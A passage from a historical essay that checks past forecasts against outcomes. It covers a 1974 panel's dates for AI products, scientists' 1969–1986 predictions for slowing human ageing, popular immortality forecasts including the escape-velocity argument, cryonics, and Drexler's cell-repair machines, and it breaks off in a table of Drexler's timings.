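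The other three had to deal with open-ended human knowledge. The tutor would adapt the course to the student's spoken answers and bodily signals. By 2023, chatbots based on large language models could hold such a conversation on almost any school subject, though without the bodily signals. The automated intelligence system would monitor incoming information, connect facts and draw conclusions that its users had missed. The systems of 1974 could search for a chain of inferences linking two facts, but people had to select the information and put it into a form the program could use. Assistants that find and read large numbers of documents on their own became widely available around 2025.

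The diagnostician is the hardest product to assign a date. It would diagnose patients from biological tests and their answers to questions. In 2018 US regulators approved a program that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a doctor reading them, but it covers only that disease and asks no questions. In 2024 Google researchers described a language model that questioned actors playing patients by text and diagnosed them more accurately than primary-care doctors did. That fits most of the definition, though the model worked mainly from what the actors told it.

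People in the field could see by the early 1980s that these dates were slipping. Margaret Boden, of the University of Sussex, reviewed the prospects in August 1983 for a meeting whose papers appear in Trappl and Vasko (1983), *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*. She thought truly flexible tutoring was a long-range task, because the program would need a detailed picture of both the subject and what the student already knew. Programs could summarise short news stories about earthquakes or hijackings, but only by fitting them to outlines that programmers had written beforehand. The following year Fortune magazine, which Muehlhauser quotes, judged that a diagnostic system better than any doctor was almost certainly "years and years away", as was an "information fusion" system much like the panel's automated intelligence system.

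### What the late products had in common

In IEEE Spectrum, the four also listed basic unsolved problems, including how to find a good way to represent a problem. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying out arrangements could take practically forever. But each domino must cover one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so it can't be done. A programmer could give a computer this representation, but nobody knew how to make a computer find it by itself, which is roughly what a machine that learns any new game has to do.

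Perception was another problem. People pick out the objects that matter from many sights and sounds, often by grasping the whole before its parts. Computers usually had to work from the parts upwards, and soon faced more possible interpretations than they could handle. Speech was particularly hard because it has no reliable gaps between words. A listener needs to know the language, and often the meaning, to tell where one word ends and the next begins.

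Understanding language also requires background knowledge, as Winograd had shown with his sentences about the city council. The four give their own example, in which a car runs over a toy in a driveway. Someone then says that "it" was your fault, that "it" shouldn't have been there, and that "it" was nicked and had to be repaved. The first "it" is the accident, the second is the toy, and the third is the driveway.

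Programs that deduced new facts from old ones had a different weakness. They slowed down as they learned more because they could not ignore irrelevant facts. They also could not handle contradictions, whereas a person can know that a whale is a mammal and still treat it as a fish when that is convenient. The four added that programs designed to be very general typically performed unacceptably badly.

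These problems explain the pattern in the table fairly well. Engineers could avoid most of them when building an identification system or an industrial robot, because they controlled what the machine had to deal with. A fingerprint is a flat pattern on a card, and a factory can fix the lighting and the position of the parts. Boden mentioned welding machines that used stripes of light to help recognise joints. The order taker had to handle only one catalogue, and came about 12 years late. The products that were 30 or 40 years late had to handle whatever a speaker, patient, student or document might present.

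The experts therefore gave near dates to products that depended on unsolved problems. The entry for the talking typewriter includes both a date in the mid-1980s and a statement that current methods were inadequate for continuous speech. The experts may have assumed that steady work would remove the obstacles, as it often does in engineering. McCarthy's view that nobody could predict when a missing discovery would come was a better guide to these products, although he was talking about intelligence in general.

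The eventual solutions owed a lot to programs that learned from very large numbers of examples, on computers vastly faster than those of 1974. Progress could then be quick. According to Naked Capitalism's *What is artificial intelligence* (2017), the winning program in an annual photograph-labelling contest was right 72% of the time in 2010 and 96% in 2015, when people averaged about 95%. Labelling photographs is only one part of perception, but programs had done it badly for decades.

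### The warning about the near and far future

The four wrote in IEEE Spectrum that they were especially conscious of forecasters' "tendencies to overestimate near-future possibilities and to underestimate longer term prospects". They also contacted critics of the field, some of whom saw little recent progress in it. They made their forecasts anyway because people have to make decisions that reach beyond a decade. Their example was new buildings, which architects normally design to last a hundred years.

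The first half of the warning fits their own dates well, but knowing about the tendency did not help them correct for it. They do not mention moving any date later to allow for it, and doing so would have been difficult because they had no way to tell whether to add five years or forty.

The second half is harder to test, because none of the nine dates is later than the mid-1980s. The 1973 paper also made one longer forecast, about hardware. Aird & Berlis report that the forecast was for a single-chip computer in 1998 that would carry out 20 million instructions a second, have 65K of memory and sell for about a dollar. By 1998, ordinary desktop processors were many times faster but cost far more than a dollar. The forecast was still a better guide to 1998 than the product dates were to the 1980s.

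Companionship is a better example of a long-term prospect that people underestimated. The 1974 article predicted that some machines would provide social conversation and even companionship, and raised the concern that people would spend less time with each other. Boden shared some of that concern in 1983, but she thought predictions of ready-made artificial friends badly underestimated the technical difficulties. She was right for more than 30 years, but millions of people now talk to companion chatbots.

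### Artificial organs and longer life

Two of the nine products, the automatic diagnostician and computer-controlled artificial organs, linked thinking machines with longer life. The definition of the artificial organs includes hearts, livers, lungs and others, and requires them to keep the whole body in balance. Heart pacemakers that responded to feedback and life-support systems for spacecraft looked like first steps. In December 1982, about three years before the panel's date, surgeons in Utah gave a dying man a permanent artificial heart. He lived for 112 days, connected by hoses to an air compressor. Machines outside the body can take over from the lungs for weeks, but no implanted device yet replaces the lungs or the liver. A heart is mainly a pump, while a liver carries out hundreds of chemical processes that engineers still cannot reproduce in a device, a difficulty separate from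 the listed unsolved problems in artificial intelligence.

The article calls it "a more doubtful possibility" that artificial organs would significantly extend human lifetimes, "barring accident". That doubt looks justified so far, since the devices have mostly kept very ill people alive until a donor organ became available. But the doubt applied only to artificial organs, and the entry for the automatic diagnostician lists longer life spans, and possibly a more crowded world, among the possible effects of better medical care. The magazine gives no date for either outcome, and neither would have required slowing ageing itself.

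## Scientists' dates for slowing human ageing, 1969 to 1986

Between 1969 and the mid-1980s, a handful of gerontologists predicted that people would be able to slow ageing before the end of the century. The most careful forecasts came from Alex Comfort, who ran a research group on ageing at University College London. In February 1970 he explained them to the Faculty of Actuaries in Scotland, whose members worked on pensions and life insurance. In his address, *Gerontology* (Comfort, 1970), he first argued that completely curing heart disease, cancer and stroke would raise life expectancy in Britain or the US by only five to seven years, and by no more than two for people aged 65, because the people saved would soon die of something else.

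Comfort wanted to slow the "clock or clocks" that make people more likely to fall ill and die as they get older. One treatment would then delay cancer, hardened arteries and most other diseases of old age together. If it worked, a treated man of 80 would have the vigour and the disabilities he would otherwise have had at 70. If he had begun treatment at 50, he would have aged only 20 years in 30.

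### The evidence from animals and cells

The best evidence came from underfed rodents. In the 1930s Clive McCay, an American nutritionist, found that rats lived much longer if he restricted their food from weaning. By 1970 several simple diets and chemicals had lengthened rodents' lives by 20 to 40%. One experiment did so only by withholding food from mice every third day. An actuary asked whether such animals just lived more slowly. Comfort said they did not, because McCay had found that underfed animals used far more energy over their lives than normal ones.

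Most of these experiments began early in life, but Comfort hoped to treat people from about 50. He admitted that a drastic change of diet halfway through life could kill a mouse, but thought a carefully planned one could still bring large gains. Richard Weindruch and Roy Walford, of the University of California, Los Angeles, supported this view in 1982, when they reported that gradually cutting mice's food from the age of one year made them live 10 to 20% longer. The larger assumption was that people would respond as mice do. A mouse lives two or three years, so even a 40% gain adds only about a year, and nobody had shown a similar proportional gain in an animal that lives for decades.

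Antioxidants might extend life without restricting food. The American biochemist Denham Harman proposed in the 1950s that free radicals, highly reactive fragments of molecules, gradually damage the body. He argued that reducing them could lengthen the lives of mice by 20%, according to *Antiageing strategy for neurodegenerative diseases*, a review. Comfort said the first treatment he would test in people was an antioxidant. He wanted one that occurred naturally and that food manufacturers did not use, because a volunteer who became allergic to a common preservative could never eat processed food again. Antioxidants would slow human ageing only if free radicals were a main cause of it and a safe dose could stop enough of them. Even the mouse results were ambiguous. Comfort told the actuaries that small experiments often could not show whether a treatment had slowed ageing or had only saved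 some animals from early deaths. He thought the large feeding experiments had settled this for diet, but he did not say the same of antioxidants.

Johan Bjorksten, a chemist in Wisconsin, developed a different theory from his work on protein gels. Tanning turns hide into leather by forming bridges between protein molecules, and in 1942 he suggested that similar bridges slowly form in the body. As he recalled in *The Crosslinkage Theory of Aging* (Bjorksten, 1976), he thought the cell's enzymes could not break them. In *Pathways to the Decisive Extension of the Human Specific Lifespan* (1977), he discussed ways to remove them, including enzymes and chemicals that pull out the metal atoms forming some of the bridges. Tissues do stiffen with age in roughly this way. But Bjorksten had to assume that the bridges were a main cause of ageing, not just an effect, and that an enzyme could cut them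 without damaging healthy protein. He had much less evidence from longer-lived animals than the researchers who studied diet had.

The fourth line of research began with human cells. Alexis Carrel, a French surgeon, had claimed in 1912 that cells could multiply forever outside the body, so biologists thought ageing must come from outside the cell. The Scientist's *Biogerontological Research* recounts how Leonard Hayflick, then in Philadelphia, overturned this belief in 1961. He and a colleague found that normal human cells divide about 50 times and then stop. If cells contained a counter, perhaps a drug could reset it. However, nobody had made an animal live longer by raising the limit, and Hayflick himself thought that cells lost important functions well before they reached it. Removing the limit might also be dangerous, because cancer cells have no such limit.

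### Comfort's dates and his plan for a human trial

Comfort first published his dates in a 1969 article called "Longer Life by 1990?" and repeated them to the actuaries. He assumed that the US would keep spending about $40 million a year on the research, and predicted that somebody would almost certainly be running an experiment on slowing human ageing by 1975. If "by good luck" one of the methods used on rodents worked directly in people, researchers would probably know of a treatment that appeared to slow human ageing within 15 years, or by 1985. He thought the gain could be 20%, perhaps more.

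He then guessed, more boldly, that "given some decent human experimentation" there would be at least one proven way to extend vigorous life by up to 20% by 1990. It would probably be simple and cheap, spread about as fast as antibiotics had, and be impossible for governments to stop. His only reservation, short of a world disaster, was that the method might be a tiresome diet. He doubted that people would go hungry to live longer, since they went on smoking.

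Comfort could give a date as early as 1975 because he thought he had found a way to test treatments without waiting for people to die, which would take 20 to 30 years. He proposed measuring several dozen things that change with age, such as the elasticity of the skin, to see whether they changed more slowly in treated people over three to five years. He took the idea from a study of about 450 people in Hiroshima, in which a combination of nine measurements correlated with age at nearly 0.90.

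Counting deaths would not have worked in a trial of this size. Comfort expected about 30 deaths in five years among 500 men aged 50. One of the actuaries, G. F. Menzies, suggested as a rule of thumb that a difference is meaningful only if it exceeds about twice the square root of the number of deaths. For 30 deaths that is about 11, so a treatment would have had to prevent more than a third of them to show a meaningful effect.

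The plan therefore depended on the measurements. A drug might keep skin elastic without delaying death. Comfort chose measurements with as little in common as possible, so that a treatment that slowed all of them had probably slowed ageing too. This was reasonable, but only a long trial could confirm it. According to *Anticipatory Measure*, a history of Comfort's work, researchers still had no validated measure of biological ageing about fifty years later.

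The 1975 date soon failed. Comfort's London laboratory closed in 1973, and in early 1975 he was in California, still offering his tests to the new US institute on ageing, "if that agency ever becomes operational". The 1985 and 1990 dates also passed without a treatment. *"Post-Protean" Public Health and the Geroscience Hypothesis*, which is sympathetic to his aims, says he was wrong about the speed of progress.

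### Expert polls of the late 1960s

Comfort told the actuaries that his predictions agreed "reasonably well" with two Delphi studies. The first, on the future of medicine, was by A. Douglas Bender and colleagues at the American drug company Smith, Kline and French, and appeared in the journal Futures in 1969. Its panel's median date for a "significant extension" of lifespan through control of ageing was 1993. The other was RAND's 1964 study, for which Comfort gave a median of 2023. His own date of 1990 was three years earlier than the drug company's and 33 years earlier than RAND's. The wording explains part of the gap, since the RAND panel was dating a gain of 50 years and a "significant" extension could mean far less.

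Comfort also mentioned that a third of the respondents in one of the two studies considered the research unnecessary. He thought this was because scientists did not understand how little ordinary medicine could still lengthen life. If he was right, many of the scientists who gave dates knew little about the subject.

For the British study *Medicines in the 1990s* (1969), the Office of Health Economics, a research body that the drug industry had set up, asked experts to forecast progress up to 1990 in several subjects, including ageing. The experts volunteered for the subjects they knew best, which made them better informed but probably also favoured people who believed in their own line of work. After a single round of comments, the editors dropped some of the "more off-beat" suggestions because they had no time to put them to the other experts. Some contributors expected 70% of cancers to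 be controllable by 1990. Comfort thought a 10 to 20% gain in lifespan would come slightly before control of all cancers, which he expected by the early 1990s.

### Forecasts from Kass to Walford

Other scientists promised more years of life than Comfort, usually with less explanation. Several of their dates survive only in press reports.

| Forecaster | Reported | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
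| Comfort | 1970 | Trial of slowing human ageing under way | 1975 | US spending maintained |
| Comfort | 1970 | Treatment that appears to slow human ageing | 1985 | Spending maintained; a rodent method works in people |
| Comfort | 1970 | Proven way to add up to 20% to vigorous life | 1990 | "Decent human experimentation" |
| Leon Kass | 1971 | 20 to 40 more useful years for some people | 2000 | Research "pursued full tilt" |
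| Johan Bjorksten | 1973 | Lifespan of 140 years | "Soon" | None reported |
| Rolf Martin | 1976 | A way to reverse ageing | 1981 to 1986 | "Intensive research" |
| Comfort | 1978 | Ageing "conquered" | Within a decade | US science and medicine mobilised |
| Bernard Strehler | 1978 | The "breakthrough" | 1981 to 2001 | None reported |
| Paul Segall | 1978 | Lifespan of 400 years or more | 1990s | None reported |

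Kass was executive secretary of a US National Academy of Sciences committee on the social effects of biology. Walter Sullivan reported his forecast in the New York Times, in *Longer life span, mainly for the affluent* (1971). Kass did not welcome the prospect of longer life, which he feared would go mainly to people who could pay for it, and he wanted limits on how society used such discoveries. Wishful thinking is therefore a poor explanation of his date, though people who warn about a technology also have a reason to say that it is coming soon. He was careful to say only that "some individuals" might gain the extra years.

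Bjorksten's forecasts seem to have become much more ambitious in a few years. The writer Robert Anton Wilson, in *Next Stop, Immortality* (1978), reported that Bjorksten's most optimistic figure was 140 years in 1973, but that by 1977 he expected to see people live to 800. Bjorksten had already used the larger figure at a press conference in 1976, and NZPA-Reuter's *Breakthrough looms in search for long life* gives context that Wilson left out. Insurers had supposedly calculated that people would live 800 years on average if they stayed as healthy as they were at 16. The average remaining life is 800 years if one person in 800 dies each year and the risk never rises.

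Bjorksten told reporters he was "shooting for the whole pot", but he thought scientists could realistically hope for about a tenth of it, or 80 extra years. Added to a life expectancy of just over 70, that makes about 150 years, close to the 140 he gave in 1973. He may have been bolder in 1977, but most of the apparent increase comes from treating a theoretical ceiling as a prediction. He gave no year for either figure. Rolf Martin, of the City University of New York, gave the near date at the press conference, speculating that "we could have the thing done in 5 to 10 years". Bjorksten said it would be a miracle if the first enzyme they had tested was the right one.

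Strehler's and Segall's dates also come from Wilson, so both need caution. He was arguing for a crash programme, and his account of Bjorksten left out a qualification. Strehler, a biologist at the University of Southern California, was optimistic by the mid-1970s, but in a 1975 paper on the social effects of ageing research he discussed a 25% longer adult life, far short of immortality. Segall, at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 1978 that he had doubled the lifespan of rats. Even if that result was sound, it would hardly justify predicting that people would live more than five times as long within about 20 years.

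By the 1980s Roy Walford had become the best-known advocate of eating less to live longer. He had developed the theory that a declining immune system helps to cause ageing, although *An Overview of Research on Aging and the Status of Gerontology Today* mentions that some of the decline may protect the body from attacking itself. Walford wrote about a future "Long Living Society" in *Maximum Life Span* (1983) and then published *The 120 Year Diet* (1986). The second title gives an age but no calendar year, and its promise is very hard to test because a reader who started the diet at 40 in 1986 would not turn 120 until 2066. Walford had better animal evidence than most of the people in the table, and readers could try his method at once.

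### The argument about funding

Many of these forecasts were conditional on money or effort, so governments can be blamed for their failure. How well that explanation holds depends on how much each forecaster asked for. The $40 million a year that Comfort asked for in his 1975 and 1985 predictions was only about a sixth of 1% of total US spending on research and development, and he described his dates as "the lower limit of speed" at that level of funding.

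The US did more than he assumed. Supporters of ageing research wanted a government institute, and they got one on 31 May 1974, after a presidential veto in 1972. Two months later, at a hearing published as the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Establishing a National Institute on Aging* (1975), the health official Charles Edwards described its first budget of $14.4 million and 179 posts. He called this a reasonable start, though considerably less than other institutes received. Not all of the money was new, because the government built the institute around existing programmes. Congress wanted it to study the social and psychological sides of old age as well as the biology.

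Its budget grew to more than $200 million a year by 1990. Comfort's $40 million was equivalent to about $135 million by then, so the institute alone was spending more than he had assumed for the whole country. Much of the money went on Alzheimer's disease and other problems of old age. Comfort did not tell the actuaries how his $40 million was divided, so spending on the basic biology may have grown by less. Even so, a lack of money is a weak excuse for the forecasts he based on existing funding. His 1985 prediction is easier to defend because he made it depend on a rodent method working in people.

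In Britain the money did run short. In early 1969 the Medical Research Council, which paid for Comfort's laboratory, asked two scientists to review the laboratory, including Peter Medawar, a Nobel prize-winning biologist who had helped Comfort get started. Medawar wrote that the experimental work "doesn't amount to very much", although he still wanted the council to support Comfort personally. The council passed responsibility for the group to the university from August 1970. A year later, in *Long life?*, Dixon (1971) still described the council as Comfort's backer and worried that an anti-ageing pill might arrive before anyone had debated it. A council member had just told a public meeting that the council spent only a small amount on such research.

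No government pursued the research "full tilt" or mobilised the country's scientists, so the forecasts that depended on this have not strictly failed. But Strehler gave a good reason to doubt that a crash programme would have worked. Silverstein reports in *Conquista da morte* that Strehler had repeatedly called for a major national commitment to ageing research. In a letter to the Senate committee in September 1974, however, Strehler advised against giving the field more than about twice its existing support. He wrote that new ideas had to come first and that "money without thought" would only discredit the field. He suggested spending about a quarter of the institute's budget on the cellular, molecular and genetic side of ageing, which would have been $3.6 million of its first budget.

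Supporters of a crash programme often compared it to the Moon landings. Strehler thought the comparison misleading, because engineers had reached the Moon mainly by applying technology they already understood, and nobody understood ageing that well. Cancer research is a closer comparison. Congress began a major campaign against cancer in 1971, and the National Cancer Institute's budget rose from about $230 million that year to about $1 billion in 1980, roughly doubling after inflation. Five-year survival among American cancer patients rose from about 50% in the mid-1970s to about 60% in the early 1990s. This was progress, but far short of the control of all cancers that Comfort had expected by then. More money would probably have helped ageing research too, without making forecast dates any more reliable.

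### Reasons for doubt at the time

There were already doubts in the 1960s, when Time reported that even the most optimistic experts saw no real sign of learning enough about ageing to extend average life dramatically beyond 70 to 80 years. Comfort himself wrote in a private letter in 1966 that he was "quite prepared" to find that ageing could not be slowed in the 20th century.

One of the actuaries, A. M. Robertson, compared slowing only one kind of ageing to putting a reconditioned engine into an old car, whose body often gives out soon afterwards. He warned that a drug that did this might leave large numbers of people alive at 90 but blind. Comfort agreed that this could happen. He had chosen varied measurements partly to find out whether a treatment slowed all the changes of ageing or only one group of them.

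Evolutionary theory gave a deeper reason to expect Robertson's problem. Medawar had argued in 1951 that natural selection barely acts on harmful genes whose effects appear late in life, because most wild animals have died of other causes by then. Old age therefore becomes a "dustbin" for many unrelated faults. If so, there may be no single process to slow, and doctors would have to treat the faults one at a time. Comfort had once held a similar view. At a London meeting in 1954 he said he doubted that one underlying process explained ageing. Strehler went further in 1962, writing that the causes were so numerous and deeply built into the body that abolishing ageing was "a practical impossibility".

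*Anticipatory Measure* links Comfort's change of approach to the threat to his laboratory, which gave him a reason to offer something of direct use to people. That may explain why he designed a human trial when he did, but it does not make his case wrong. Underfed rodents developed many diseases later than usual, which is hard to explain if every fault has to be treated separately. The feeding experiments were a strong reason to look for a treatment, but they gave very little help in predicting when one would arrive, since McCay had published the basic result more than 30 years earlier and nobody had yet turned it into a treatment for people.

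Hayflick objected that researchers knew too little about ageing itself. Writing in 2001, he argued that knowledge of the diseases of old age had far outpaced knowledge of the process that makes people vulnerable to them (Hayflick 2002). On that view, the position in 1970 was even worse. Comfort thought a treatment could come before an explanation, and pointed out that the standard blood test for syphilis worked although its inventors had based it on a false idea. Food restriction had likewise lengthened rodents' lives before anyone could explain why. But trial and error is much slower in people. Testing whether a diet lengthens life takes about three years in mice and decades in humans. Comfort needed his measurements to shorten the human test, but he could not show that they tracked ageing without either a better theory or a very long wait.

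Hayflick and Comfort testified in February 1978 to a US House of Representatives committee that was considering life extension. Asked whether the public would support a full-scale attack on ageing, Comfort said that most people would refuse an offer to live to 110, but might like to "take 80 years to reach 60". The committee was more interested in the services that old people already needed. Richard Greulich, of the National Institute on Aging, told the committee that it did not have to plan for "any imminent introduction" of technologies that would greatly lengthen life.

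## Popular forecasts of immortality, 1972 to 1989

In November 1978, nine months after the House hearing, Robert Anton Wilson told readers of the magazine Future Life that most of them had a good chance of living through a "Longevity Revolution", and that some would never have to die. He was one of several popular authors who predicted dates for the end of death based on gerontologists' hopes of slowing ageing. These authors had no laboratory results of their own. Their main contribution was the argument that people don't need a cure for ageing now if smaller advances can keep them alive until one arrives.

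### Esfandiary and other popular writers

F. M. Esfandiary, the son of an Iranian diplomat, gave the boldest dates. Bidoun's *The Future Takes Forever*, a profile that draws on his papers, recounts that he played basketball for Iran at the 1948 Olympics, worked for the United Nations and published three novels before turning to futurism around 1970. He thought people would soon live forever because life expectancy kept rising and doctors could already restart or transplant a heart. Once surgeons could move a brain into a new body, he reasoned, people would in practice be immortal. This was poor evidence that immortality was near. Most of the rise in life expectancy had come from preventing deaths among the young, a new heart leaves the rest of the body as old as before, and a transplanted brain would go on ageing.

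Esfandiary gave at least three dates for immortality. Wilson's *Human Intelligence Increase* (1980) quoted him as claiming, "If you can survive the next 20 years, you will probably never die", which puts the threshold at about 2000. In a June 1981 Future Life article, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Up-Wing Priorities (1981)*, he wrote that "around 2010" life expectancy would be "indefinite", disease would be gone, and death would be "rare and accidental – but not permanent". He added that people would think all this normal by then, so the breakthroughs would have to come well before 2010. In a lecture called "The Longevity Revolution of the 1980s", he said that anyone still around in 50 years had an "absolute guarantee" of living forever, which points to the 2030s.

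These dates don't necessarily conflict, since someone can reasonably think immortality probable for people who reach 2000 and certain for those who reach 2030. But he seems to have become less sure of the later date. In Voice Media Group's *His Name Is FM-2030*, a profile from after he changed his name, he gave people who reached 2030 only "a very good chance" of living indefinitely.

The new name referred to the year of his hundredth birthday, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) explained it as a sign of his confidence in the future. He did not base the year on research. Bidoun found in his notebooks that he had also considered FM 2020, FM 2050 and FM 2121.

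Other writers were vaguer. Albert Rosenfeld, a former science editor of Life, interviewed many of the American researchers for his book *Prolongevity* (1976). Wilson (1977), in *Science Faction Shelf*, reported that they all thought a great jump in lifespan was really possible "very soon", though some meant 70 extra years and others meant centuries. He also reviewed *The Immortalist*, in which the novelist Alan Harrington demanded that society hire scientists and "hunt down death like an outlaw", without setting a date. Timothy Leary, the psychologist famous for promoting LSD, combined life extension with moving into space and raising human intelligence, but Wilson's review gives no year for any of this.

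Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw reached a larger audience with *Life Extension* (1982), a best-seller that recommended large doses of vitamins and other antioxidants. People remember them more for this advice than for any date. That advice, like Walford's diet, would take decades to test.

Wilson was more careful with his own date. In 1980 he expected the first longevity pills between 1980 and 1995, but called this "only a guess" because nobody could estimate the timing. He argued that more scientists were working on life extension than had worked on atomic energy in the 1930s, and that governments would spend heavily once they suspected a rival of having an anti-ageing formula. The comparison with atomic energy is weak because by 1939 physicists had split the uranium atom and could see how a chain reaction might work, while gerontologists had nothing as definite to build on. By 1995 no pill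 had been proven to slow human ageing, and none has been since.

### How a small gain was supposed to lead to immortality

In 1978 Wilson set out in four steps what he called the basic argument of the "Immortalists", people who wanted to abolish death.

1. According to the insurance tables, an American in their forties had about 30 years left and would die around 2008.
2. Bjorksten had suggested in 1973 that people might soon live to 140. If so, someone aged 40 would live until 2078, and someone aged 20 until 2098.
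3. Other researchers were predicting lifespans of 400 to 1,000 years. They might be three or four generations too early, but a person who lives until 2078 can wait that long.
4. Each further gain keeps people alive for the next one, until medicine removes the limit altogether.

John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, made a similar argument before Wilson, in an April 1949 editorial that appears in Fight Aging!'s *John W. Campbell, Editor of Astounding Science Fiction, Described Actuarial Escape Velocity*. Campbell expected medicine to add as much as 30 years of useful life within about 20 years, and perhaps another couple of decades in the 20 years after that. He also expected longer lives to speed up the research. A scientist who finished training at 35 and then did research for 25 years could do 55 years of research if he lived 30 years longer.

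Campbell concluded that at some point a child would be born who could receive "a series of little extensions", each just long enough for the child to live until the next. Nobody could identify that child's birth date until the final techniques existed, but he guessed that it had already passed.

The argument now goes by the name of escape velocity, the point at which remaining life expectancy grows by at least one year per calendar year. A simple formula shows why the rate matters. Suppose someone has 30 years left, and medicine adds g years to that figure every calendar year. Each passing year uses up one year and gives back g, so the time left shrinks by 1 − g a year. The person therefore lives another

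30 / (1 − g) years.

If g is 0.2, the person lives another 37.5 years. Medicine adds 6 years during the first 30, 1.2 years during those 6, about three months during the 1.2, and so on. Each gain keeps the person alive for the next one, as Wilson said, but the gains total only 7.5 years. At g = 0.5 the person lives another 60 years and at g = 0.9 another 300, and the limit disappears only when g reaches 1.

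The forecast therefore depends on medicine reaching that rate before the person dies. A large first gain allows more time for this but is not enough by itself. If Wilson's 40-year-old received the full 100 years that Wilson imagined, and medicine then added 0.2 years of life per year, the person would die after 125 years. For comparison, American life expectancy at birth had been rising by about two months, or 0.17 years, per year.

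Both writers assumed much faster progress than this. Campbell's figures imply a g of 1.5 for the first 20 years and about 1 for the next 20, so he had already assumed escape velocity. Wilson's second step requires a g of more than 2, because people already in middle age would have to gain 70 years of life before 2008. Nobody has ever lived to 140, the figure he called "relatively tame". Comfort had hoped for a gain of up to 20%. Extending the 40-year-old's remaining 30 years by 20% would add six years and delay death from 2008 to around 2014, leaving hardly any time for the later breakthroughs.

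Two years later Wilson was more modest about the first gain. He wrote that even a drug that lengthened life by only 10 or 15% would have an immense psychological effect, raising expectations and speeding up research. A smaller first gain is easier to believe, but the later steps would have to add much more, because 10 or 15% of 30 years is only three to four and a half years.

Even at a g of 1, people would still die from accidents and from the diseases that kill people of their bodily age. If everyone had a constant 1 in 200 chance of dying each year, half would be dead within about 140 years.

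Wilson believed progress would be fast enough because he thought it was accelerating. He wrote that experts had become more optimistic about longevity with each poll, and cited one from 1964 that pointed to the early 21st century and two from 1969 that pointed to 1993 and 2017. These polls are weak evidence of a trend because the pollsters had asked about gains of different sizes, so experts could have answered both "early 21st century" and "1993" without changing their minds.

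His other evidence came from outside medicine. He reported that the speed of travel had increased a thousandfold since 1900, and the speed of communication ten-million-fold. He also described the historian Henry Adams's calculation that the next great jump in human progress would be complete by about 1922, and admitted that things had not moved "quite that fast". Rapid progress in travel and communication is no reason to expect rapid progress against ageing.

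Some of today's campaigners for longer life accept that the optimists of the 1970s were too early. In 2009, a writer at Fight Aging! compared Wilson's article with their own recent writing, found the tone very similar, and argued that biotechnology in the 1970s had been too primitive. According to the post, work that one postgraduate could do in a few months in 2009 for tens of thousands of dollars would have taken whole laboratories and tens of millions of dollars in the 1970s. If this is right, the cost of each experiment fell enormously in 30 years, but g did not come close to 1 in that time.

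### Cryonics as a fallback

Cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them, was meant for those who would die before medicine could save them. Evan Cooper, one of its founders, promised readers of an early book practical advice on securing immortality "even if you die before the methods of reanimation and prolongation are perfected" (Cooper, in *Immortality*). Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, made a similar proposal in 1962 and became much better known for it.

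Under the formula, freezing is attractive because medicine can then advance at any speed, however slow. At −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the chemistry of the body practically stops, so a frozen person no longer uses up a year of life every year. To be revived, the person needs freezing to preserve whatever in the brain holds memory and personality, an organisation to keep the body cold for decades or centuries, and people in the future who are able and willing to do it. The second condition had already failed by 1979, when it emerged that several bodies in a vault at Chatsworth, California, had thawed after the money for their upkeep ran out.

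Wilson reported that a majority of cryonics experts polled by the publisher McGraw-Hill in October 1975 expected freezing to be perfected and safe by 2000. He did not say who the experts were or how many took part. People who work on freezing know the most about it, but they are also the most likely to believe in it.

He added that Paul Segall had several times revived frozen hamsters whose hearts and brain waves had stopped. Segall had probably cooled them to around freezing point, which is far easier than storing them in liquid nitrogen. Eight years later the engineer K. Eric Drexler, a supporter of cryonics, wrote that adult mammals frozen and thawed whole failed to revive. By 2023 researchers could store a rat's kidney at a very low temperature, warm it and transplant it successfully. Nobody has done this with a human body, so the date of 2000 was wrong.

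Few people have taken the offer. Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024) reports just over 200 people at the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Arizona and about 200 at the Cryonics Institute in Michigan. Price may be part of the reason. In 2020 Alcor charged about $220,000 for a whole body and $80,000 for a head, according to SCENARIO Magazine's *The Zombie Futurist* (2020).

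### Drexler's cell-repair machines

Drexler made the case for cryonics much more specific and brought thinking machines into it. As a student he had looked briefly at the cryonicists and decided they were "probably a bunch of crazies". He changed his mind while studying molecular machines, as he told a life-extension festival at Lake Tahoe in May 1985. In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, Drexler (1985) started from the fact that living cells already contain such machines. A ribosome, for example, builds proteins one piece at a time from genetic instructions.

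He expected engineers to learn to design proteins and use them as parts for simple machines. They would use these to build tougher machines, which he called assemblers, that could put molecules exactly where a designer wanted them. Assemblers could make a computer small enough to fit easily inside a human cell. The computer would direct tiny tools that examined the cell's molecules, compared them with what a healthy cell should contain, and repaired the differences. If this worked, doctors would need to know only what young tissue looks like and how to restore it, not what causes ageing.

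In *Engines Of Creation* (1986), published a year later with a foreword by Marvin Minsky, Drexler considered how long this would take. He imagined one pessimist who thought human engineers would need a hundred years to develop advanced repair machines and another who thought they would need a million. He replied that even a million years of work could fit into one calendar year if machines did the engineering.

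Drexler concluded that a machine with the structure of a brain could think about a million times as fast as a person, and could do a year of an engineer's work in ten seconds. He based this on a comparison of brains with electronics. The connections between nerve cells respond in thousandths of a second, while experimental electronic switches were a hundred million times faster. Signals also travel about a million times faster in electronics than along nerves. He thought researchers could build such a machine without understanding intelligence, by mapping a brain one cell at a time and copying its pattern of connections.

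He described EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, as evidence that machines could already do some design work. Lenat won a national naval war game in 1981 and 1982 with fleets that he and EURISKO had designed. Lenat gave the program about 40% of the credit for the 1981 fleet and himself the rest.

Drexler's single year has two problems. It begins only when the fast machines exist, and he expected people to build those machines with assemblers, so the fast machines could speed up the design of repair machines but not the invention of assemblers. Thinking a million times faster also does not make an experiment run a million times faster. Drexler answered that assemblers could build apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once, and that precisely made parts would need less testing. This answer is reasonable for a motor or a computer but less convincing for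 medicine, because a doctor who wants to know whether a repaired patient stays well for 50 years still has to wait 50 years, however many patients there are.

Drexler gave dates for some of these developments and refused to for others.

| Event | Drexler's timing | Calendar years | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated design and robotics start to shorten engineering projects sharply | 1985: about 20 years, plus or minus 10 | 1995–2015 | Design software improved steadily; AI able to do long engineering tasks came in the 2020s |
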